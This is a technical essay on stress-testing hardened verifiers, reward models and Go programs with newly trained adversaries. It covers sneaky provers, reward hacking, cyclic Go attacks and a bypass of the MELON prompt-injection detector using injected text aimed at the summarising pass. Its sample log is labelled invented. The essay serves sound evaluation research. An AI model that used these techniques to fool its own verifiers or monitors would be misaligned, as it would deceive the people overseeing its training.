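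A prover trained by reinforcement learning doesn't use the verifier's gradient, so making that gradient unusable won't stop it. The prover can still get too little information to learn from if the verifier returns only yes or no, gives nearly every output an extreme score, or randomises its answers. For random defences, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the randomness and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

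Checklists also can't supply the idea behind a good attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined the papers describing thirteen defences, identified reasons why each defence might fail, and built attacks around those reasons. More recently, Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence that looks for hidden instructions in the data that an agent reads. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. An automated search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. Given full details of the design, the search found text that told any system summarising the file to ignore the planted instruction, and its success rate rose to 95%.

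Their 2025 guidance for language-model defences recommends attacks that work directly on text, because gradient methods are still unreliable for language models. It also recommends using human attackers as well as automated methods, and advises developers against designing a defence around one particular attack.

### The positive control

The positive control checks for all of these causes at once, including plain bugs. The tester runs the same attack, with the same starting model, reward and budget, against a verifier it should beat. Carlini and colleagues suggest using a similar model without the defence, a defence that others have already broken, or a model built to be weak. If the attack fails there too, the test is inconclusive, and the tester has to fix the attack before trying again.

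Anil and colleagues had such a control, a verifier trained alongside a prover that always cooperated. Under attack, this verifier accepted every false claim, so the attacks' failure against their main verifier was informative.

An attack that beats an unhardened verifier may still miss a rare flaw in a hardened one, so success against the unhardened verifier is only weak evidence that the attack would find such a flaw. A more demanding control is to copy the hardened verifier and plant a known flaw in the copy, such as a phrase that makes it accept any answer. The tester can then try rarer phrases to estimate how obscure a flaw can be before the attack stops finding it.

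### A sample log

This log applies the procedure to the proof grader from the earlier example. All numbers are invented. Each count out of 200 is the number of practice problems on which the grader accepted a wrong proof, with one count per seed.

| Stage | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version 6, fully frozen. It rejects 9 of 200 correct proofs (4.5%, limit 5%) |
| Attacker | Same model family; sees scores but not weights; 8,000 steps |
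| Reward | The grader's score if a separate model finds an error in the proof, otherwise −2 |
| Control: version 0, before hardening | 124, 117 and 131 of 200 |
| Control: version 6 with a planted phrase | Two of three seeds find the phrase |
| Start: final in-loop adversary | 2, 3 and 2 of 200 |
| Start: early checkpoint | 3, 9 and 2 of 200 |
| Start: base model | 1, 0 and 3 of 200. In the run with 0, every attempt earned −2 on 94% of steps |
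| Repeat of that run, with an instruction to alter one step of the proof | 4 of 200 |
| Best run continued to 16,000 steps | 17 of 200 |
| Sealed test of the best 8,000-step attacker | 20 proofs on each of 500 problems. A judging model reports breaks on 31 problems, and two mathematicians confirm 22 (4.4%, limit 2%) |
| Result | Claim refuted |

A tester who had started only from the final in-loop adversary would have seen at most 3 breaks in 200 (1.5%) and might well have reported that the claim held. The run of 16,000 steps lies outside the claimed budget, so it doesn't count against the claim, but it shows that the attack was still improving at 8,000 steps. If the developers now train version 7 on the 22 confirmed proofs, this attacker becomes part of the hardening, and testers will need a new one for version 7.

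## What fresh adversaries found in trained verifiers

Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. each trained verifiers, froze them, and then attacked them. On two toy tasks, the verifiers rejected nearly every false claim. On school mathematics, most verifiers became harder to fool over successive training rounds, though the gain depended on the verifier's size. One hardening method gave only patchy protection against attackers trained on a different reward.

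### Two toy tasks

In the simpler task, the prover sees one bit, 0 or 1, and sends the verifier one of 16 symbols. The verifier has to work out the bit from the symbol, and the prover always tries to make it answer 1. The prover can't send the symbol "1" when the bit is 0, or the symbol "0" when the bit is 1, but it can send any of the other 14 in either case. A sound verifier therefore answers 1 only when it receives the symbol "1". The verifier learned this rule after about 400 training iterations.

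The other task is a visual search. The prover sees a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels that contains a small plus sign, and it always claims that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only part of the grid, and the prover sends it a list of 32 numbers as advice on where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when the plus was blue. When the plus was red, the prover pointed to whichever patch looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

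Anil and colleagues then trained each prover against the frozen verifier for 500 steps, nearly to convergence. In a separate attack, they optimised the messages directly for up to 300 steps. The verifiers scored 1.0 in three of the four tests and 0.99 in the fourth, the direct attack on the visual search. Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover scored 0 in all four. Every verifier still accepted all the true claims.

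This score seems to be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The paper's tables call it precision, the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, but a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0. The text also calls it specificity, which fits the numbers. If so, about one false claim in 100 got through in the fourth test.

The near-perfect scores partly result from selection. Anil and colleagues trained the verifier in the one-bit task until it withstood the attacks. For the visual search, they reported the best of four runs, at the checkpoint that did best under attack, and they note that performance under attack fluctuated throughout training. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce a sound verifier, but they don't show that it usually does. Both attacks also started from the in-loop prover. This hardly matters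 in the one-bit task, where a tester could check all 16 symbols one by one, but an attacker with a different starting point might have found other weaknesses in the visual search.

### School mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues tested language models, for which nobody can check every possible message. They added 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT to a collection of school word problems and hardened verifiers over five rounds, numbered 0 to 4. Each verifier learned to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. Round 0 used solutions from the initial prover, and later rounds changed only the mix of old and new solutions. The number of solutions per problem and the amount of training stayed constant, so a later verifier can't have improved just by seeing more data or training for longer.

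The in-loop sneaky prover needed more and more training steps, but this did not prove that the verifier had improved, because the sneaky prover shared its weights with the helpful prover. The two roles may have interfered with each other, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The researchers therefore trained sneaky-only provers with each of the three rewards: acceptance first (as in the loop), wrongness first, and acceptance alone. These new provers trained for up to 8,000 steps, compared with 4,000 per round for the in-loop provers.

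All three attackers needed more steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, so the earlier trend was not just a side effect of shared weights. The table shows how the results of acceptance-first hardening varied with the verifier's size, measured by pretraining compute.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
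| 1/1,000 | The acceptance-first and acceptance-alone attackers kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

The result at a hundredth of the prover's compute is this experiment's strongest evidence for hardening. The attackers were new, had three different rewards, and could train for twice as long as the in-loop prover. But they came from the same model family and worked on the same kind of problem, and they might have succeeded with a longer run. At a thousandth of the prover's compute, hardening made exploits slower to find, but it took several rounds to keep attackers from finding any within the budget.

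Larger verifiers were generally harder to exploit, but the one as large as the prover gained nothing from hardening. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also say poorly chosen training settings could explain the failures of both the largest and smallest verifiers. Until someone repeats the experiment with better settings, a developer whose verifier is as large as the prover shouldn't count on the gains seen in a verifier a hundredth of that size.

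The rising step counts are harder to interpret partly because the score an acceptance-first or wrongness-first attacker had to reach depended on the same round's helpful prover. If later helpful provers wrote more convincing solutions, that score rose, and the attacker could need more steps even if the verifier had not gotten better at spotting errors.

The researchers also tuned the mixture of old and new solutions on verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, according to whether robustness during training rose over the rounds. This partly selected for a rise at that size. They used the same mixture at the other sizes without further tuning, which makes the result for verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute more convincing, though it may have put some of the other verifiers at a disadvantage.

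Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers without training an attacker. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the helpful prover and checked whether the verifier scored a correct one highest. With up to 2,560 samples per problem, this test can expose a verifier that is right about most solutions but strongly overrates a few wrong ones. Verifiers from later rounds did better, but each judged solutions from its own round's prover, so the wrong solutions may also have become easier to recognise.

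### What the successful solutions looked like

The solutions that fooled the verifiers during hardening became less absurd over time. One problem was to find how many glasses of lemonade were left after a seller had sold 60% of 120. Early in round 1, a wrong solution with a high score included a discussion of the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculation about the seller's relatives. Late in round 3, the prover solved a problem about painting rooms almost correctly, but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer was four gallons of paint when three were enough.

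Another high-scoring solution from round 3 made a more obvious error, claiming that November has 11 days. The researchers had GPT-4 rate short portions of the solutions. The average rating of wrong solutions rose over the rounds, but the rating of their worst portion stayed very low. The provers had learned to confine their errors to a smaller part of the solution. These errors could fool the small verifier, although GPT-4, a more capable model, could still find them.

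### Hardening with a different reward

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version of the loop in which they rewarded the prover only for getting its solutions accepted. In each round, they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added correct and wrong solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained the most, and those as large as the prover gained less.

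Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before this attack no longer succeeded within 8,000 steps. The researchers then used the acceptance-first and wrongness-first rewards to attack verifiers with 1/1,000 and 3/1,000 of the prover's compute. The verifiers became more resistant to these attacks over the rounds in some cases but not in others. Testing only with the in-loop reward would have shown a much more consistent improvement.

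A verifier hardened against a prover rewarded only for acceptance may encounter fewer kinds of deliberate error than one hardened against a prover told to deceive it. That could explain the uneven protection, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family. They recommend adding a range of standard attacks, with and without access to the weights. They also note that they used a single dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions, and that their method needs known answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether a verifier hardened this way would resist a false step in a research proof or a fault in a long program.

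### Later work on hardened verifiers

Hardening can also make the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee cite results from Kirchner and colleagues in which a prover trained to be checkable reached about 60% accuracy, while one trained only to be correct reached 80%. To avoid this loss of accuracy, they divide the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue convincingly for a wrong one in its sneaky role.

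In Kim and Lee's experiment, a solver based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy on school problems, and the solver and translator together reached 56.9%. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%. Separating the solver from the translator therefore preserved accuracy, but there is less evidence that the verifier improved. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1. However, Kim and Lee trained one translator for both roles, so their comparison has the same weakness that led Kirchner and colleagues to train separate sneaky provers. It also covers only two rounds, and the attacker was part of the training loop.

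Developers also harden reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues report that their attack stopped working after two rounds of hardening, and that chatbots could train against the hardened models for three times as many steps without reward hacking. The second result is better evidence of robustness, because these chatbots played no part in the hardening. But a chatbot in training, like any attacker rewarded only for acceptance, may miss flaws that a sneaky prover would find.

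*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports a more modest result from the same kind of test. Its researchers trained new chatbots against hardened and unhardened reward models and had another language model compare the replies. The judge preferred the chatbot trained against the hardened model in about 46% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 39% to 43%; the rest were ties. The chatbots trained against hardened models also drifted less from their starting behaviour. Both findings are consistent with less exploitation of the reward model, but neither measures how many bad replies it still scored highly.

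A further experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* shows that a verifier that keeps learning during an attack is harder to exploit than a frozen one. The researchers updated a verifier each round using the true quality of the programs a search procedure produced. The programs reached a true quality of 0.297, compared with 0.178 against the frozen verifier, and were still improving after 250 steps. The frozen verifier overrated the programs by 0.037 on average, while the updated one underrated them by 0.101.

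The updates stopped this search from earning inflated scores, but they also made the verifier underrate the kind of program the search produced. Underrating these programs is safer than overrating them, but it could lead the verifier to reject good ones. The search also supplied the examples for the updates, so its failure to keep exploiting the verifier doesn't show how a new attacker would fare.

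Hardened agents are a useful comparison, although they carry out tasks instead of judging them. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) describes web agents trained to withstand malicious instructions placed in web pages. The unhardened agent completed 74.89% of its tasks without interference, 48.07% against the attackers used in hardening, and 23.00% against Kimi-K3, a model that had no part in the training. Hardening raised the last figure by 7.72 points, so the protection carried over to an outside attacker, but every version of the agent still lost at least 47.66 points when Kimi-K3 attacked. Kimi-K3 was also a more capable model and had not trained against the finished agent, so this mainly tested the agent against a stronger attacker, not a newly trained one.

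### Training against verifiers with known flaws

Most of these experiments can't measure exactly how far a verifier's score departs from the truth. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes a task where this is possible. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, and a model has to explain the decision. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true score rewards explanations that cite such features and penalises those that cite irrelevant ones.

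The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several deliberately flawed verifiers and scored every explanation with the exact verifier as well. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Extra features never reduced its score, so the model began to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. On 96 held-out cases, the flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

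The researchers had not hardened any of these verifiers, so the experiment shows what an undetected flaw can do, not how often one survives hardening. Some flaws did no measurable harm. Models trained with a verifier that lacked one of the rules had true scores of 0.875 and 0.840. A model trained with a language-model judge scored 0.865, though the researchers ran that test only once. These verifiers gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations in the right order, and the training method depended mainly on the ranking.

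The researchers therefore measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true scores. A tie counts as half an error. The verifier that rewarded padding had a selection error of 0.208, and one that looked only at the final decision had 0.504, about the same as guessing. The measurement needs no trained attacker, but it does need pairs of explanations whose true scores are known. In the main set of runs, the harm roughly followed this formula:

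> damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how far the model's final true score falls below the score it reaches after training against the exact verifier. The selection error is s, and u is the share of training steps that provide a learning signal. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that tended to score explanations too high and 0.77 for those that tended to score them too low, so the same amount of ranking error did about 2.3 times as much damage when the verifier scored too high. Such a verifier can reward a bad habit that the model can learn, whereas one that scores too low mostly withholds some of the reward for good work.

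These constants did not replicate in a second implementation, which gave about 0.57 and 0.18. Overgenerous verifiers again did more harm, but the estimate of how much more was too uncertain to confirm the earlier ratio. The verifier that rewarded padding reduced the true score in all ten replication runs, and in seven the reduction was more than twice its standard error. The reductions ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original run. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and the number of weights they trained, but none accounted for it.

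The hacked model also continued to pad its citations on cases from real access policies, citing nearly every feature. The share of its citations that mattered tied for the lowest of any version tested, yet its combined score of 0.779 was the highest because the scoring favoured indiscriminate citation on these cases.

One replication used the same flawed verifier to train a weaker and a stronger version of Phi-3.5-mini. The weaker version started with a true score of 0.672, and the verifier caused only 0.017 of damage, too little to distinguish from chance. More preliminary training raised the starting score to 0.764, and the damage grew to 0.087. A test with only the weaker version would probably have missed the flaw.

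## Hardened Go programs beaten by newly trained opponents

Tseng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on programs that play the board game Go. They examined three defences, froze each defended program and trained new opponents against it. Every defended program lost most of its games to at least one new opponent. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's summary, adds that these attacks took more compute to find than an attack on an undefended program.

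A Go program chooses moves instead of grading someone else's work, so it isn't a verifier. But to choose well it has to evaluate positions, which its neural network does by estimating the chance of winning from each one. The new opponents won by leading it into lost positions that it rated as safe, much as a sneaky prover gets a wrong solution accepted. The test procedure also applies to verifiers, as does the question of whether training on some examples of a weakness removes the rest of it, but the win rates do not. Go has no direct counterpart to false rejection, and the nearest check is whether a defended program still plays well in ordinary games.

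Several features of Go should make robustness easier to achieve than in language models. The best programs play far above human level, so a lack of general skill can't explain their failures. An opponent can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, whereas a prover can write any text. The final score shows who won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded. The researchers also knew of a specific attack to defend against, and it is simple enough that a person can teach a beginner to stop it.

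### The cyclic attack

The defended programs are all based on KataGo, which was the strongest open-source Go program at the time. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it examines. Without search, the 2022 network played at the level of a top-100 European professional, according to *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the later networks need only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest rating any human has reached.

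In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this rule. The attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur easily would. Instead, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, it keeps predicting that it will win, even many moves after the ring is lost.

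The original attacker won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and 72% at ten million. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand.

Tseng and colleagues trained their new attackers in the same way. Each attacker plays against a frozen copy of the defender and learns only from its own moves. It searches with 600 visits per move and queries the defender's network to predict the replies. Training begins against a defender with very few visits. Each time the attacker wins often enough, typically 75% of games, the defender's visit count rises, usually by doubling. This gives the attacker some wins to learn from at each stage.

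### Results against the three defences

The table shows how often each attacker won at different levels of search by the defender. The last column is the attacker's training compute divided by the defender's. The attacker's total includes the training compute of the model it started from. For the nine-round defence, the defender's total also includes the compute used for the in-loop attackers.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's win rate at the defender's visits per move | Attacker's share of the defender's compute |
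|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| More positions added, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
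| Nine rounds | Last in-loop attacker, trained further | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic ("atari") | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | Just under 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic ("stalling") | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo learns by playing against itself. From December 2022, its developer, David Wu, started about 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. He added more positions as players online found other versions of the attack, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

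The project page *Early adversarial training* reports that by May 2023 the network, playing without any search, won 94.1% of games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new network. The retrained attacker won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still built a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

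Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May version. One of their attackers found another cyclic attack and built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. The researchers suspect the defence had reduced the range of attacks that worked, so the attacker had to be more precise.

Another attacker found a new strategy, called the gift attack. Go's superko rule forbids recreating an earlier board position. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and relies on capturing one in return, but superko forbids that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo.

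KataGo's network receives an input that marks which moves the superko rule forbids, so it had the information it needed. Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, he suggests that the network overgeneralises. The rule almost never matters, and the same shape is usually harmless because the moves leading to it come in a different order.

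In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of these attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic attacker won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. The gift attacker, which had won 91% at 512 visits, won none of 200 games. A tester who reran only these two attackers would have concluded that the network was robust.

Tseng and colleagues instead took the cyclic attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the new one. The training used 293 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), less than 1% of the compute used to train the new network. The resulting attacker built a larger, elongated ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training because games against a defender with so much search required a lot of compute. Wu's additions had patched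 the specific attacks but not a close variant.

The gift attacker's training also showed how an attacker can exploit the test instead of the defender. Games that reached a move limit were scored on the board as it stood, and the attacker began dragging out many games to reach that limit. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions that scored as wins but would lose if play continued. They changed the reward to count games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. When they made the penalty worse than that for any ordinary loss, the share fell to zero.

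### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The nine-round defence resembles the hardening loops for verifiers. In each round, the researchers trained the defender, then trained the attacker against the new defender. During its training, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. It soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and the final defender beat the attackers from all previous rounds.

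Over the nine rounds, training the defenders to stop known attackers took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Some attackers failed to beat their own round's defender at moderate levels of search, but those defenders still weren't robust, because the last attacker beat them when the researchers played every attacker against every defender.

That attacker had trained further against the final defender, and no defender had trained against the resulting version. It won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained two attackers that had never played against the defenders from earlier rounds. One started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, but still learned to build a ring. The ring contained links that are normally secure, and the attacker left many of its own stones "in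 atari", meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. At the end, the attacker threatened to cut one of the links. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing an exposed stone, but it repaired the link instead and lost the ring.

The other attacker started from the finished cyclic attacker and passed on its first few turns. When KataGo plays White, it could end the game and win on points by passing too, but a default setting prevents this. *Iterated adversarial training* notes that turning off the setting defeats this attacker. The researchers expect that if they had trained with the setting off, they would have found a different attack. Changing one setting can make an attacker's win rate fall sharply without improving how the program handles rings.

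Both attackers had slightly more search than the defender when they won at 512 visits, but this doesn't explain their success. Even with no search, these two and the gift attacker won 13% to 29% of their games against defenders with 512 visits. With only 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%.

The defence modestly weakened the network in ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 visits, the undefended network won 66% of its games against the final nine-round defender, a difference of about 107 rating points. The defender was still far above human level.

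### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group of stones is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

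Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer for 563 GPU-days, using much the same method as for KataGo. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. But the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The 467% share in the table is so high because the transformer trained only briefly and the figure includes the original attacker's training. The further training alone used about 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

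The researchers also tested the transformer's judgement directly, using a position on an 11-by-11 board that contained a ring and was winning for Black. With 512 visits, the transformer's estimate of White's winning chance averaged 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. A verifier could be tested in a similar way, by comparing two nearly identical inputs that differ only in the feature suspected of causing the error. More search also reduced the transformer's error, with its estimate for White in the original position falling to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

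These results show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks, though a deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The original cyclic attacker won 70.44% of games against their purely convolutional network but only 23.91% against the mixed one. Each game started from one of 24 openings that already contained a ring, and the researchers had trained both networks on human games.

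The mixed network clearly handles known ring positions better, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against it. KataGo's May 2023 network had done much better than this against the original attacker, yet further training of that attacker was enough to defeat it. KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the strongest of them misreads complicated fights less often. That is evidence of better ordinary play, but there seems to be no published test yet of whether newly trained attackers can beat these networks.

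### Why the same weakness kept returning

All the successful new attacks on the defended programs were cyclic, except the gift attack. The attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo learned to stop particular versions without learning the general rule that connects them.

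Wu attributes this to the huge number of different ring positions. A ring may be large or small, for example, and the group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. These features combine with many others, and rings rarely occur when KataGo plays against itself, so it has little data to learn from. An attacker probably finds one or two flaws by chance and then concentrates on exploiting them, because it has little incentive to look for more. One successful attacker therefore gives little idea of how many other flaws KataGo has.

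The starting points also limit what we can learn from these experiments about the variety of attacks. None of the new attackers began with random weights. Most began from models that already used the cyclic attack, so it isn't surprising that they found more versions of it. Only two began from the early checkpoint that didn't use rings. One found the gift attack, and the other developed the atari version of the cyclic attack. That second run is better evidence that cyclic flaws are easy to find than the runs that started with the cyclic attack, but two runs are too few to estimate how many other kinds of weakness exist.

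Tseng and colleagues compare the atari attacker with one that starts from random weights and first practises against a public KataGo network with a single visit per move. The comparison is reasonable because a real attacker could do the same. The early checkpoint had taken 164 GPU-days to train, compared with 2,223 for the full original attacker. A strong Go player isn't necessarily a better starting point. An attacker that the researchers started from KataGo's own network made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps.

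### How much the defences helped

The best evidence that the defenses partly worked comes from games in which the defender had a lot of search. The original attacker won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the atari and stalling attackers won only 4% and 5% against the nine-round defender. Above about 1,024 visits, the gift attack also no longer worked well. Wu attributes this to the fact that KataGo only has to look two or three moves ahead to see the problem. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, the fatal mistake can come long before the ring is captured.

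*Beyond the Board*'s claim that attacks came to require more compute is less clearly true at lower levels of search. The atari attacker was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, including the training of its starting checkpoint. The original attacker took longer to learn to exploit the undefended network. The attack that beat the May 2024 network also required little new training, although its starting model had already used 3,378 GPU-days. Whether the defence increased the compute needed for an attack therefore depends on how much search the defender uses and whether the attacker can reuse earlier training.

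The win rates at 4,096 visits could also be low because the attackers were weak. The atari attacker's progress had levelled off by the end of its training, but the original attacker had made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The last in-loop attacker won 59% of its games against the same nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, so a tester with only the atari and stalling attackers would have badly underestimated how exploitable the defender was.

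A language-model verifier may also let its developers vary how much compute it uses for each verdict, so a tester should attack it at the setting they plan to use. If an attack fails only when the verifier reasons for longer, the verifier is still vulnerable at the lower setting. Raising the compute limit may be a useful defence, but the attacker should then be allowed to train against the new setting too.

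Tseng and colleagues also checked whether a person could reproduce the attacks without computer help during the game. Against the December 2023 network, their Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to make the narrow cyclic attack work at 512 visits. But he succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, even though that attack had been developed against a later network. He carried out the gift attack at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. He also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found the attack against it the easiest.

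By one of the researchers' criteria, a robust program never makes a losing mistake that an ordinary human player would consistently avoid. None of the defended programs met this criterion. Because defending against a fixed attack took so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suggest developing more efficient ways to find varied attacks, or training programs against a population of different opponents instead of mostly against themselves.

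## Holding out a family of errors from a reasoning or proof verifier

Newly trained attackers exposed gaps in KataGo's defences. A tester can look for such gaps more directly in a reasoning or proof verifier by removing one family of errors from the training data, retraining the verifier, and measuring how many errors of that family it accepts. If it accepts about as many as it did before hardening, it has probably learned to reject only the errors in its training data.

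This leave-one-family-out test doesn't replace a fresh adversary, but its advantage is that the tester knows exactly which errors the hardening left out.

### Five families of errors

The families should differ in what a verifier has to do to catch them. These five cover many of the errors in written mathematics:

| Family | Example | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slips | The solution multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54 | Redo the calculation |
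| Unjustified steps | The proof asserts that a sum is even and gives no reason | Ask whether the step follows from earlier ones |
| Misapplied theorems | The proof applies a theorem about continuous functions to a function with a jump | Compare the theorem's conditions with the facts at hand |
| Missing cases | The proof covers even numbers and never mentions odd ones | List the cases and look for gaps |
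| Circular arguments | The proof of a lemma relies on the theorem that the lemma is meant to prove | Trace what each claim depends on |

### The procedure

1. Define the families in writing, with rules for borderline errors.
2. Label each wrong solution with every family it contains.
3. Choose one family and remove every solution that contains it from all the training data.
4. Retrain the verifier from its original starting weights.
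5. Test it on wrong solutions from the held-out family and on correct solutions.
6. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat until each has been held out once.

The tester also needs an unhardened verifier and one trained on all five families, so the full test involves seven verifiers and six training runs. Each run has to start from the original weights because a verifier trained on all five families has already learned from the held-out one, and further training without that family won't reliably undo this.

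"All the training data" includes the verifier's prompt and the examples used to tune settings and choose the final version. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a verifier that checks each step of a solution against a list of error types. The list omits calculation errors because function calls to outside tools can often handle them. To hold out circular arguments from a verifier like this, the tester would also have to delete their entry from the list.

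If an in-loop adversary supplies the training data, the tester has to filter errors from the held-out family out of its output in every round and give the adversary no reward for them. Otherwise the adversary will probably drift towards that family, because the verifier never learns to reject those errors, and less and less of its output would be usable.

None of this removes what the base model learned about circular arguments from ordinary text before hardening. The unhardened verifier's result shows how much that knowledge helps.

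### Labelling the wrong solutions

Many wrong proofs contain several errors. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of university-level theorems. They asked the experts to analyse the whole proof instead of stopping at the first error, because models often make a minor error before the one that invalidates the argument. The experts separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

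A leave-one-family-out test can use both kinds of label. The tester should remove from the training set every proof that contains an error from the held-out family, even a minor one. In each test proof, the only fatal error should belong to that family. Otherwise, if the held-out family is circular reasoning, the verifier may reject a circular proof because of a calculation slip.

Labels that record only the first error in a proof are not enough to hold out a family of errors. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote each proof step in ordinary language together with a formal version, and Lean checked the formal steps in order. When one failed, another model decided whether the mathematics or only the formal code was at fault, and assigned the failure to one of ten classes. If a tester removed every proof in the "missing case" class from these data,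 a proof with an unjustified assumption in step 3 and a missing case in step 7 would remain, because it would be classed by its first error.

The class labels can also be wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to judge 30 flagged steps from each of six classes without showing it the labels. It found nothing wrong with 26 of the 30 steps labelled as misapplied theorems. Most of these steps had apparently failed in Lean for formal reasons, so the team dropped this class and three similar ones, which together made up 35.8% of the incorrect proofs. If a tester had held out the misapplied theorems, and the rest of each proof had been sound, a perfect verifier would have accepted 26 of the 30 proofs and the tester would have recorded a false acceptance rate of 87%.

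The remaining classes are better but still flawed. The judge also found no fault with 13 of the 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, the largest class.

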